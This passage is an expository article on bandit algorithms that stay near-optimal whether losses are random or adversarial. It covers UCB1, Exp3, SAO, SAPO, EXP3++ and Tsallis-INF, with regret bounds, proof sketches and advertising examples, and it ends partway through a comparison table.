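# Learning agents that cannot tell whether their environment is random or adversarial

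## What separates a random environment from an adversarial one, and how is learning measured in each?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to make a series of decisions when the result of each one arrives before the next is due. Its simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and must choose which one to play with each coin. The original motivation was clinical trials, where a doctor must pick a treatment for the next patient knowing only how earlier patients fared. Thompson studied the problem with such trials in mind in 1933, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

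Later work split over where the payoffs come from. One tradition assumes that chance produces them at fixed but unknown odds. The other assumes nothing about them, so its guarantees hold even if an opponent sets every payoff to make the learner fail. The two traditions use quite different algorithms, which makes it hard to choose one for a learner that does not know which assumption fits its situation.

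### The repeated choice

Take a website with K advertisements and room to show one. Each visitor is a round, and T is the total number of rounds. In round t the site picks an advertisement, or arm, Aₜ, and pays a loss ℓₜ(Aₜ), a number from 0 to 1. Let the loss be 0 if the visitor clicks and 1 if not. (Much of the literature counts rewards instead; the conversion is reward = 1 minus loss.)

The site observes whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another one. This restriction is called bandit feedback, and it causes most of the difficulty. An investor can use the day's share prices to work out how any other portfolio would have done, but the site can judge an advertisement only by showing it to visitors. It must therefore divide its rounds between exploring arms it has little data on and exploiting the arm that has done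 best so far.

### Random and adversarial losses

In a stochastic environment, each arm a has a fixed loss distribution with mean μ(a), and every loss is an independent draw from that distribution. For example, an advertisement that one visitor in ten clicks on has a mean loss of 0.9 in every round. If μ* is the lowest mean among the arms, the gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ(a) − μ*, the average extra loss from playing a once instead of the best arm.

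An adversarial environment may produce any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. The standard example in Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is spam filtering, where spammers change their messages to get past the filter. The term is slightly misleading, because no adversary need exist. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) considers network routing, where how well a route performs varies with traffic in ways that no fixed distribution describes. The definition also allows random losses, so a regret guarantee against an adversary holds for random data too. The converse does not hold, as *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) points out.

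An oblivious adversary fixes every arm's loss in every round before round 1. An adaptive adversary is stronger because it sets each round's losses after seeing which arms the learner chose in earlier rounds, though not the current choice. The distinction matters only when the learner randomizes its choices, because an oblivious adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate its choices in advance and set the same losses.

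### Regret and pseudo-regret

Total loss alone is a poor measure of learning. If nobody ever clicks on anything, every strategy loses T. The usual yardstick is regret, which compares the learner with the single arm that turns out best in hindsight:

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(Aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

A learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best arm only if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds means the learner lost an average of one more click per thousand visitors than the best arm would have.

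Pseudo-regret is a weaker measure, in which the comparison is with the arm that is best in expectation:

R̄(T) = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(Aₜ)] − minₐ E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a)]

Here E is the average over all the randomness, both in the losses and in the learner's own choices. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, and on random data it can be much smaller, because the arm that is best in hindsight owes part of its lead to luck. On random data it also has a convenient form. If N(a) is the number of times the learner plays arm a in T rounds, then

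R̄(T) = Σₐ Δ(a) · E[N(a)]

so bounding the pseudo-regret comes down to counting how often the learner plays each inferior arm. Against an oblivious adversary, pseudo-regret and expected regret coincide. Against an adaptive one both are harder to interpret, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note: had the learner played one arm throughout, the adversary might have set different losses.

### UCB1, for random losses

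The best-known algorithm for stochastic bandits is UCB1 ("upper confidence bound"), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). In terms of losses, it works as follows.

1. Play every arm once.
2. In each later round t, compute for every arm its average observed loss minus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm so far.
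3. Play the arm with the lowest result.

The quantity in step 2 is an optimistic estimate of an arm's mean loss, the lowest value that is still plausible given the data. (With rewards it is the highest plausible mean, hence the name "upper confidence bound".) Suppose that by round 1,101 the site has shown advertisement A 100 times with an average loss of 0.90, and advertisement B 1,000 times with an average loss of 0.88. Subtracting the allowances, 0.37 for A and 0.12 for B, gives scores of 0.53 and 0.76, so UCB1 shows A, which has the lower score. UCB1 chooses an arm either because the arm is good or because the learner knows little about it, and in the second case the learner finds out more by playing it.

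The proof is short enough to sketch. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the chance that their average misses the true mean by more than c, in a given direction, to e^(−2nc²). With c = √(2 ln t / n) that chance is at most t⁻⁴, so small that all such misses together, over the whole run, add only a constant to the regret. Now suppose that no estimate misses and that the learner has already played an arm with gap Δ more than 8 ln T / Δ² times. Its allowance is then below Δ/2. Its average is at worst one allowance too low, the optimistic score subtracts another, and so the score still lies above μ*. The best arm's score lies at or below μ*. UCB1 therefore leaves the inferior arm alone. Each play of that arm costs Δ on average, which gives

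R̄(T) ≤ 8 Σ (ln T / Δ(a)) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ(a)

with the first sum over the inferior arms. The algorithm needs to know neither T nor the gaps. Seldin's textbook gets the constant down from 8 to 6 with a slightly smaller allowance. The logarithm itself has to stay: Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no algorithm which does well on every stochastic problem can grow more slowly than ln T.

### Exp3, for arbitrary losses

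Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a probability for each arm, uses these probabilities to draw an arm at random each round, and never settles on one. For K arms and T rounds, the version for losses in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi starts with probability 1/K on every arm and uses a learning rate η = √(2 ln K / (TK)).

1. Draw an arm according to the current probabilities and observe its loss.
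2. Divide that loss by the probability that the arm had of coming up, and add the result to the arm's running total. Add nothing to the other arms' totals.
3. Give each arm a weight e^(−η × its running total), rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and use them as the probabilities for the next round.

The division in step 2, called importance weighting, corrects for the losses the algorithm doesn't observe. Suppose an arm has probability 0.1 and its loss this round would be 0.8. The algorithm records 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 if it plays the arm and 0 if it doesn't, so the recorded loss averages 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is the true loss. This holds for every arm in every round, whatever the adversary has done. Without the division, rarely played arms would appear to have low losses only because few of their losses were added to the total.

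A single round changes the probabilities very little. With K = 2 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.0083. If the first visitor ignores advertisement 1, the advertisement's running total becomes 1 / 0.5 = 2 and its probability drops from 50% to 49.6%.

The analysis yields a pseudo-regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2. The first term is the regret from starting with no information, which is large when a small η makes the algorithm learn slowly. The second comes from noise in the estimates and grows with η, because the algorithm reacts faster to each estimate. The value of η above balances the two terms, giving a bound of √(2TK ln K). If T is not known in advance, η can decrease over time, and the bound rises only to 2√(TK ln K).

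These bounds apply to performance averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates vary widely, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that the regret of a single run might be as large as T^(3/4), about 32,000 for a million rounds. They built a variant, Exp3.P, that keeps regret within logarithmic factors of √(KT) with high probability.

### What the two rates amount to

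For two arms, with a gap of 0.1 in the random case, the two guarantees cap the pseudo-regret at these values:

| Rounds T | UCB1, random losses | Exp3, any oblivious losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 737 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 1,665 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,474 | 16,651 |

UCB1's figure is larger than Exp3's in the first row because UCB1's guarantee has a large constant, which exceeds Exp3's square root over a short run. But UCB1's figure grows more slowly. Making the run a hundred times longer adds 368 to UCB1's figure and multiplies Exp3's by ten.

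The gap matters as much as the horizon. With a gap of 0.001 and a million rounds, UCB1's regret bound is about 110,000, which is useless because playing the wrong arm every round would give a regret of only 1,000. Random data with tiny gaps can be as hard as any adversarial data, up to logarithmic factors. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, some losses force an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 when T is at least K. Their proof uses random losses and makes one arm better than the rest by roughly √(K/T). For two arms and a million rounds, that gap is 0.0014, too small to detect reliably in the time available. This result is consistent with the logarithmic rate, which assumes that the gap stays fixed as T grows, because the gap in the lower bound shrinks with T.

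### Each algorithm in the other's environment

UCB1 makes no random choices, so an adversary can compute its next move. Suppose there are K = 2 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, and in each round the adversary assigns loss 1 to the arm UCB1 is about to play and 0 to the other. UCB1's total loss is then 10,000. The two arms' losses also sum to 10,000, so one of them has a total loss of at most 5,000, and the regret is at least 5,000. The same construction gives every deterministic algorithm a regret of at least T/2. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* attributes this result to Cover.

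On the hostile sequence, UCB1 sees a loss of 1 in every round, so its two averages stay equal and it alternates between the arms. The adversary's table therefore gives arm 1 a loss of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and arm 2 the reverse. Any periodic pattern in the traffic that lined up with the site's rotation would do the same damage without an adversary. UCB1's records would look the same if nobody ever clicked on either advertisement. Choosing an arm by coin flip in each round would lose about 5,000 on this table, and Exp3's guarantee limits its expected loss to 5,167.

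Exp3's trouble with random data is milder. The original algorithm chooses arms using exponential weights, except in a small fraction γ of rounds, when it picks one uniformly at random in case an arm that began badly improves later. For two arms and a million rounds, the tuning that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues recommend makes γ about 0.0009, which forces some 450 plays of the worse arm regardless of the evidence. With an easy gap of 0.5, those plays add about 225 to the regret, roughly equal to UCB1's guaranteed upper bound of 223 on its total regret. At a hundred million rounds, forced plays add about 2,250, while UCB1's bound rises only to 297. With a gap of 0.1, the regret from forced plays does not exceed UCB1's bound until about 1.4 billion rounds. Exp3 still learns on random data, but the exploration that protects it against an adversary keeps adding regret that grows as √T.

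Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that Exp3 keeps its adversarial guarantee without forced exploration, which the three-step version above omits. Dropping forced exploration removes the obvious source of waste, but it does not prove that regret grows logarithmically on random data. In 2012, the regret of this simpler version on random data was unknown.

In *The best of both worlds* (2012), Bubeck and Slivkins compared the two failures and asked whether a single algorithm, without being told which environment it faces, can keep its regret to about √T against an adversary and to a power of log T when the losses are random. They then presented their own algorithm, SAO, and the field has worked on the question since.

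## Can a learner assume randomness and switch when the data look wrong?

SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal) starts by assuming that the losses are random. After each round, it checks whether the data still fit that assumption. The first time they don't, it switches to an algorithm designed for adversarial losses for the remaining rounds. Researchers call this design test-and-switch or detect-and-switch.

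To learn fast on random data, an algorithm must very rarely play arms that look bad, so an adversary can hide a change on those arms. In *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019), Bubeck argued that the whole difficulty is to sample these arms often enough to detect an adversary, while playing them only about log T times in T rounds if the data are random.

### SAO with two arms

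Bubeck and Slivkins explain the idea with a simplified algorithm for two arms and an oblivious adversary. The algorithm keeps two averages for each arm. The plain average is the mean of the losses the learner has observed from that arm. The weighted average is the sum of the arm's importance-weighted losses, as in Exp3, divided by t, the number of rounds so far. It estimates the average loss per round if the learner had played that arm in every round. With λ = 12 ln T, the algorithm works as follows.

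1. Explore by choosing an arm with a coin flip in each round. Stop once the two weighted averages differ by at least 24λ/√t. Call the arm with the lower average the leader, the other arm the rival, and the number of rounds so far τ.
2. In each later round t, play the rival with probability τ/(2t) and the leader otherwise.
3. After each of these rounds, check the lead: the rival's weighted average must exceed the leader's by at least 8λ/√τ and at most 40λ/√τ.
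4. Also check the agreement: an arm's plain and weighted averages must lie within 6λ/√t of each other for the leader, and within 6λ/√τ for the rival.
5. If either check fails, switch permanently to Exp3.P, the high-probability variant of Exp3.

Suppose that exploration ends after 10,000 of a million rounds, with an average loss of 0.5 for advertisement A and 0.6 for B. (Ending this early requires much smaller constants than those in the proof.) The chance of showing B is then 50% at first, 5% by round 100,000 and 0.5% at the end, so the learner shows B about 23,000 more times on average.

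### What each check catches

The lower limit on the lead detects when an advertisement looked worse only during exploration. If B's loss drops to 0.4 as soon as exploration ends, A's lead, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks from 0.1 to a third of that by round 15,000, where it meets the lower limit. The algorithm then switches, before B's total loss falls level with A's at round 20,000.

The upper limit is needed because the learner will still play the rival thousands of times, even though a rival that gets worse confirms the learner's choice. If B's loss jumps to 1 after exploration, its 23,000 remaining showings each add 0.5 more loss than A would. That totals about 11,500, while √T is 1,000. The lead reaches the upper limit around round 12,000, after roughly 900 of those showings and about 460 in extra loss.

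The agreement check compares the plain average of the losses the learner incurred on an arm with a weighted average that estimates the arm's mean loss over all rounds. On random data, both averages approach the same mean. They differ when the arm's losses drift, because the plain average gives most weight to the period when the learner played the arm most. In the example, 59% of B's showings fall in the first tenth of the run. If visitors become keener after round 100,000 and both advertisements' losses fall by 0.1, A's lead does not change, so the lead check passes. By the end, though, B's plain average is about 0.56 and its weighted average is about 0.51, which is twice the difference that the agreement check allows.

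### Strict enough for an adversary, loose enough for chance

An adversary who knows the checks can choose losses that barely pass them, so the checks must limit how much damage is possible while they pass. The proof first shows that, however the adversary sets the losses, the weighted average is very likely to be close to an arm's true average over all t rounds. With high probability, the error is less than 3λ/√t for the leader and 3λ/√τ for the rival. Together these errors are smaller than the minimum lead of 8λ/√τ. So while the lead check passes, the leader is the better arm in hindsight, and the learner's regret is its own loss minus the leader's.

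One part of that excess comes from the leader's plays, whose average loss exceeds the leader's true average by at most 9λ/√t (6 from the agreement check and 3 from estimation error). Over at most t plays, this adds up to at most 9λ√t. The other part comes from the rival's plays, each of which incurs at most 49λ/√τ more loss than the leader on average (40 from the lead check, 6 from the agreement check and 3 from estimation error). There are on the order of τ log T such plays, so together they add on the order of λ√τ log T. Since λ is a multiple of log T, the total stays within a constant times √T log² T. Exploration adds no more than that, because it lasts only while the arms look alike, and after a switch Exp3.P adds regret of about √T.

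Random data must pass the same checks, although the learner rarely samples the rival, B. By round one million in the example, the algorithm multiplies each observed loss of B by 200, which makes the estimate noisy. The schedule τ/(2t) samples B just often enough to keep the noise around 1/√τ, its level when exploration ended. The limits on the lead follow from a bound on the estimation error. On random data, the two weighted averages together miss their means by at most 8λ/√τ. Exploration stopped at a measured lead of about 24λ/√τ, so the true gap lies between 16λ/√τ and 32λ/√τ, and every later measurement lies between 8λ/√τ and 40λ/√τ. Bubeck and Slivkins call it surprising that the two demands are compatible.

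Exploration lasts on the order of (λ/Δ)² rounds. The rival gets about log T times as many plays, and each play adds Δ to the regret. For two arms, this gives a regret bound of order log³ T / Δ on random data, compared with √T log² T against an oblivious adversary. The full algorithm for K arms retires arms one at a time and adjusts its sampling more smoothly. Its regret is of order K log K log² T / Δ on random data, where Δ is the smallest gap, and √(KT) log^(3/2) T log K against any adversary, including adaptive ones.

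These are statements about growth rates, and the constants are enormous. With λ = 12 ln T, a gap of 0.1 and ten billion rounds, the two-arm version would choose arms by coin flip for about 4.4 billion rounds and earn about 220 million less than the better arm would have over those rounds. UCB1's guarantee limits the loss to about 1,840 for the whole run. Bubeck and Slivkins did not try to tune the two-arm version and described their solution as a "theoretical proof of concept".

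### SAPO and its weak tests

The SAO paper left open whether an algorithm could match UCB1's log T exactly. The extra logarithm comes from retesting discarded arms. A discarded arm may become good at any time, so the learner has to keep testing it, at longer and longer intervals to keep the number of tests small. If the intervals double, a million rounds have room for about 20 tests. With a gap of 0.1, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality requires about 2,760 plays to tell whether a discarded arm has become as good as the best one, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. Twenty such tests use about 55,000 plays. In general, for a gap of Δ, running log T tests of log T / Δ² plays each adds log² T / Δ to the regret. To reduce this to log T / Δ, the learner has to limit each test to a fixed multiple of 1/Δ² plays, however long the run, and a test on so little data will sometimes be wrong. Accepting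 an error rate of one in five, for instance, cuts the 2,760 plays to about 320.

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, built SAPO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Pseudo-Optimal") around such weak tests. SAPO discards an arm once its average loss is clearly higher than the best arm's, and records that average and an estimate of the gap between them. It then tests the discarded arm in phases, playing it with lower probability per round in longer phases so that every full phase contains about the same number of plays. The test fires if the arm's observed losses over any stretch of the phase total clearly less than its recorded average predicts.

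If the phase runs its full length without the test firing, the next one is twice as long. If the test fires, the phase ends at once, the next one is half as long (down to a minimum), and a counter for that arm goes up by one. SAPO switches to Exp3.P when a counter reaches about 15 ln(T/δ), where δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance. Simpler checks on the arms still under consideration and on the learner's total loss can also trigger the switch.

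The proof allows each test to fire falsely with probability up to 0.21 and to miss a real improvement with probability up to 1/25. For a million rounds and δ of one in a million, the counter has to reach 415 to trigger a switch. An arm can have at most about 850 phases, because every quiet phase doubles the phase length and no phase can outlast the run. A false switch would therefore need almost half of the tests to fire on random data, and the chance of that is negligible because each does so at most about a fifth of the time.

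SAPO can wait for hundreds of alarms, even if a discarded arm really has turned good, because regret against an arm can be negative. As long as the arm performs as badly as its record suggests, the learner does better than it would have by playing that arm throughout, and this builds up a surplus. A quiet phase of length L adds roughly L times the estimated gap. If the arm turns good in the next phase, which is twice as long, the expected increase in regret before that phase ends is at most about 0.42 times that amount. Halving the phase length after each alarm keeps later increases small too.

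| Algorithm | Random losses | Adversarial losses | Measure against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAO, two arms | log³ T / Δ | √T log² T | regret, oblivious adversary |
| SAO, K arms | K log K log² T / Δ | √(KT) log^(3/2) T log K | regret, any adversary |
| SAPO | Σ log T / Δ(a) | √(KT log T) | pseudo-regret, any adversary |

All the bounds omit constant factors. The SAPO proof as written gives K√(T log T) in the adversarial column, but Auer and Chiang state that a finer analysis yields the bound shown. The last column matters more. SAPO's surpluses and losses balance on average over many runs, but in an unlucky run the tests may miss a change for a long time, and the regret may be far above √T. Auer and Chiang proved that any algorithm with the log T rate has this weakness.

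### What the switch costs

Neither algorithm ever switches back. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes how a bot may repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, to make it look unpopular. If one afternoon of this sets off a check in January, a site choosing which advertisements to show will run Exp3.P until December, even if every later visitor is genuine.

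Both algorithms also need to know the horizon in advance, since their thresholds contain ln T. Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, attribute this requirement to the permanent switch. The usual remedy is the doubling trick, in which the learner guesses a short horizon and restarts with twice the guess whenever it runs out. But each restart discards what the learner knew and incurs the logarithmic regret again. Over a million rounds, 20 restarts multiply SAPO's bound on random data by about ten, and in general restarting this way turns log T into log² T. Even the best known restart schedules add a logarithmic factor in one environment or the other, as Zimmert and Seldin note in *Tsallis-INF* (2018).

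The most serious drawback is that the fast rate holds only if every loss comes from a fixed distribution. Lykouris and colleagues object that the analysis breaks down for inputs even slightly different from that. In the earlier example, the keener visitors are enough to make the agreement check fail, leaving only the √T guarantee, even though A is the better advertisement in every round by the same margin and a learner could safely have kept showing it. Such departures need not weaken the guarantee this much. Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, started from Exp3 instead of a stochastic algorithm and kept a polylogarithmic rate under contamination, provided that the contamination does not, on average, cut the gap by more than half.

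Bandit feedback is part of the difficulty. A learner that sees every arm's loss can compute the regret so far of a simple strategy such as follow-the-leader, which always plays the arm with the lowest total loss to date. It can then switch when that regret grows too large, without testing whether the data look random. In *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning*, Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024) treat this as the problem of a skier who rents skis without knowing how long the season will last, and who should buy once the rent paid approaches the purchase price. Their algorithm switches to a worst-case algorithm at most once, at a partly random threshold. On every sequence, its expected regret is at most about 1.58 times the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and the worst-case algorithm's guarantee, plus 1. They also prove that no algorithm can get that factor below 1.43. Under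 bandit feedback, the learner can't observe follow-the-leader's regret, so SAO and SAPO have to rely on statistical tests.

A learner that tests its data can switch modes more than once and can tolerate slight corruption. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously*, studied linear bandits, in which each arm is a known list of features and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Their algorithm moves between a stochastic and an adversarial mode depending on its test results. If an adversary alters otherwise random losses by a total of C, its regret is of order log² T plus C, so a small disturbance adds little regret. The tradeoff is an extra factor of log T in its regret on purely random data. Researchers have since extended test-and-switch to other settings,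 including losses with occasional extreme values. However, *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) surveys algorithms with and without tests and finds that those without them typically adapt better to environments between purely random and fully adversarial.

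## Can one rule work in both environments without ever deciding which it is in?

Instead of switching, a single algorithm can keep its adversarial guarantee throughout and do better when the data are random. Seldin and Slivkins designed EXP3++ to do this by running Exp3 with some extra exploration of each arm. The learning rate limits the regret against an adversary, and the extra exploration lets the algorithm estimate the gaps between arms.

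In the version that Seldin and Lugosi published three years later, the extra probability for an arm is 256 ln t / (t Δ̂²), where Δ̂ is a cautious estimate of the arm's gap. The learner therefore explores an arm less once it is clearly worse than another. An adversary can make the estimates misleading, so the extra probability also has a ceiling of ½√(ln K / (tK)). Exploring every arm at the ceiling for T rounds adds at most √(KT ln K) to the regret, and the total against an oblivious adversary stays below 4√(KT ln K), twice Exp3's bound.

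On random data, the 2014 version has regret of order log³ T, plus a constant of order Δe^(1/Δ²), which is about 10⁴² when the gap Δ is 0.1. Seldin and Lugosi estimated the gaps from plain averages instead of importance-weighted totals. This removed the constant and reduced the regret to order log² T, which is still a factor of log T more than UCB1's.

The last logarithm is hard to remove because a learner that explores as little as UCB1 has very noisy estimates. To match UCB1's rate, it may play an arm with gap Δ only about ln T / Δ² times, or with probability about 1/(Δ²t) in round t. Zimmert and Seldin calculated that the noise in the arm's importance-weighted total can then grow in proportion to Δt. The expected difference between that total and the best arm's grows at the same rate, so waiting doesn't help. With a gap of 0.1, for example, the inferior arm's total should exceed the best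 arm's by about 100,000 after a million rounds. But by then the learner plays the arm once in 10,000 rounds and multiplies each loss it observes by 10,000, so the noise can be as large as 70,000.

### Follow-the-regularised-leader

Zimmert and Seldin's own algorithm, Tsallis-INF, never estimates a gap. It belongs to a family called follow-the-regularised-leader, or FTRL. Plain follow-the-leader is deterministic and therefore easy for an adversary to exploit. FTRL chooses the probabilities w(a) that minimise

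Σₐ w(a) L̂(a) + Ψ(w) / η

Here L̂(a) is arm a's running total of importance-weighted losses, as in Exp3. The first term estimates what the learner would have lost so far by using the probabilities w in every round. The second term contains the regulariser Ψ, which is lowest when all arms are equally likely and rises as the probabilities concentrate on a few arms. The learning rate η sets the balance between the two terms. The learner chooses almost uniformly when η is very small and follows the leader when η is very large.

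Exp3 is the member of this family with Ψ(w) = Σ w(a) ln w(a), the negative Shannon entropy. Solving the minimisation gives the exponential weights described earlier.

### The Tsallis-INF rule

Tsallis-INF uses Ψ(w) = −4 Σ √w(a) instead. Up to scaling and constants, this is the negative of the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, which is related to Shannon's entropy. INF stands for "implicitly normalized forecaster". In round t, the algorithm works as follows.

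1. Set the learning rate η = 2/√t.
2. Give each arm the probability w(a) = 4 / (η(L̂(a) − x))², where x is the number below all the running totals that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Draw an arm, observe its loss and update the arm's running total as in Exp3.

No formula gives x directly when there are many arms, but Newton's method finds it in a few iterations if started from the previous round's value. With η = 2/√t, the weight formula simplifies to t / (L̂(a) − x)².

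Suppose that in round 100 two advertisements have running totals of 0 and 20. Their probabilities are 100/(0 − x)² and 100/(20 − x)², which sum to 1 when x is about −10.58. The first advertisement therefore has a probability of about 89.3% and the second about 10.7%. If the site shows the second and the visitor ignores it, the algorithm adds 1/0.107 ≈ 9.35 to the second advertisement's total, and its probability falls to 6.4% in round 101. If the site shows the first and the visitor ignores it, the first advertisement's total rises by only 1/0.893 ≈ 1.12, and the second's probability rises to 11.6%.

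An arm's probability falls as the inverse square of its total's distance from x, which is much slower than Exp3's exponential decline. If two arms have a gap of 0.1, the worse arm's total is about 100,000 higher after a million random rounds. Tsallis-INF still plays that arm about once in 10,000 rounds, whereas Exp3, with its learning rate set for a million rounds, would play it about once in 10³⁶. When the totals differ by Δt and t is large, Tsallis-INF plays the worse arm with probability close to t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). A learner has to explore at this rate to match UCB1, and Tsallis-INF does so without knowing Δ.

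This calculation puts the expected totals into the formula and ignores their noise, which is as large as the lead, so it makes logarithmic regret plausible but doesn't prove it.

### The self-bounding argument

The proof avoids the noise because it doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. It combines two facts about the regret. Below, w(a) is the average probability of playing arm a in round t, and a* is the best arm.

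**Bound the regret for any losses.** The standard analysis of FTRL splits the regret into two costs. One arises because the regulariser keeps the learner from concentrating on the best arm, and the other because noisy estimates move the probabilities around. With the square-root regulariser and a learning rate of order 1/√t, both costs have the same form. Apart from smaller terms, for some constant C,

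R̄(T) ≤ C Σₜ Σ_{a≠a*} √(w(a) / t)

The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The regret is therefore at most 2C√(KT), whatever the adversary does.

Most of the new work went into leaving the best arm out of the inner sum. Once the learner has found the best arm, it plays that arm with probability close to 1, so including it would add about 1/√t in round t, or about 2√T in total, even if the learner made no more mistakes. The refined analysis shows that the contribution of noise to an arm's term is proportional to √w(a) · (1 − w(a)). For the best arm, this is at most 1 − w(a*), the combined probability of the other arms.

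**Write down the regret for random losses.** In a random environment, every play of arm a costs Δ(a) on average, so

R̄(T) = Σₜ Σ_{a≠a*} Δ(a) w(a)

**Combine the two.** The regret equals twice itself minus itself. Using the upper bound for the doubled part and the exact expression for the subtracted part gives

R̄(T) ≤ Σₜ Σ_{a≠a*} [2C √(w(a) / t) − Δ(a) w(a)]

**Maximise each term separately.** Nobody knows the probabilities, but each bracket has a largest possible value. It occurs at w(a) = C² / (Δ(a)² t) and equals C² / (Δ(a) t). Since the sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + ln T,

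R̄(T) ≤ C² Σ_{a≠a*} (1 + ln T) / Δ(a)

For example, if C = 1 and the gap is 0.1, then in round 10,000 the bracket is largest when the inferior arm's probability is 1%, where it equals 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001. At a probability of 4%, both terms are 0.004, so the bracket is zero. The upper bound grows with the square root of the probability, while the true regret grows with the probability itself, so a learner that played the inferior arm much more often would have more regret than the upper bound allows. The second step fails against an adversary because playing a given arm may not add any regret in a particular round. The first step still holds, so the √(KT) guarantee remains.

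In *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck gives a complete proof in about a page, for a slightly different regulariser that Zimmert, Luo and Wei introduced. Bubeck found the result astonishing because FTRL uses none of the statistical reasoning that earlier stochastic algorithms rely on. He and Audibert had published nearly the same algorithm in 2009, three years before SAO, but had designed it only to remove the factor √(ln K) from Exp3's adversarial bound.

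The second step needs only a fixed gap between the arms. The losses themselves may drift, so Tsallis-INF keeps its logarithmic rate even with the keener visitors who trigger SAO's agreement check. If the second step allows for errors, the argument also covers random losses that an adversary has partly altered.

### Why the power 1/2

Zimmert and Seldin also analysed regularisers built from other powers of the probabilities, w(a)^α with α between 0 and 1. Exp3's entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. The limit as α approaches 0 is the log-barrier, −Σ ln w(a), which grows without bound as any probability nears zero.

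For a power α below 1, the probability of an inferior arm on random data is roughly proportional to (ηΔt)^(−1/(1−α)). Setting this equal to the target, 1/(Δ²t), and solving for the learning rate gives

η ∝ t^(−α) · Δ^(1−2α)

At α = 1/2 the exponent of Δ is zero, so the learning rate doesn't depend on the unknown gap and all arms can share one rate. That rate is of order 1/√t, which is also the right rate against an adversary. For any other α, each arm needs its own learning rate, tuned to its gap. Even if a learner knew the gaps, this tuning would weaken its guarantee against an adversary to order T^α + T^(1−α). With α = 3/4 and a million rounds, that is over 30,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

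Wei and Luo (2018) had already come close with Broad, a log-barrier algorithm from *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits* that has logarithmic regret on random data without using tests or gap estimates. Broad tracks how much its noisy estimates have added to its regret. When that amount grows too large for the current learning rate, the algorithm halves the rate and starts again. Its regret bound is the square root of the product of K ln T and a sum that stays small while the learner concentrates on one arm. On random data, the regret limits this sum, as in the argument above.

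| Algorithm | Power α | Random losses | Adversarial losses | Extra machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | K log T / Δ | √(K L* log T) + K log T | restarts |
| Tsallis-INF | 1/2 | Σ log T / Δ(a) | √(KT) | none |
| EXP3++ (2017) | 1 | Σ log² T / Δ(a) | √(KT log K) | exploration based on gap estimates |

The bounds omit constant factors and, for EXP3++, a term that depends on T only through logarithms. Δ is the smallest gap, and L* is the total loss of the best arm. Tsallis-INF is the only one of the three whose rates match the known lower bounds in both columns. Unlike SAO and SAPO, it also doesn't need to know the horizon.

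### The guarantees in numbers

For the algorithm described above, Zimmert and Seldin proved a pseudo-regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 against any adversary. If the losses are random and one arm is strictly best, it is also at most

Σ_{a≠a*} (4 ln T + 12) / Δ(a) + 4 ln T + 1/Δ + √K + 8

where Δ is again the smallest gap. With K = 10 arms, a gap of 0.1 for each inferior arm and a million rounds, the bounds are about 12,650 and 6,130.

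A less noisy loss estimate lowers both figures. The reduced-variance version, due to Zimmert and Lattimore, starts from a guess of 1/2 for every arm and applies importance weighting only to the difference between the guess and the observed loss. Take an arm with probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.8. The ordinary estimate is 4 if the learner plays the arm and 0 if not. The reduced-variance estimate is 0.3/0.2 + 0.5 = 2 if the learner plays it and 0.5 if not. Both average 0.8. The algorithm makes this correction only for arms with a probability of at least 16/t, and it doubles the learning rate to 4/√t. The bounds become

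- 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16 against any adversary
- Σ_{a≠a*} (ln T + 3) / Δ(a) + 28K ln T + 1/Δ + √K + 32 on random data.

The table gives their values for ten arms and a gap of 0.1, next to the bounds for UCB1 and for Exp3 with an unknown horizon.

| Rounds T | Tsallis-INF, adversarial | Exp3, adversarial | Tsallis-INF, random | UCB1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,570 | 960 | 3,723 | 6,635 |
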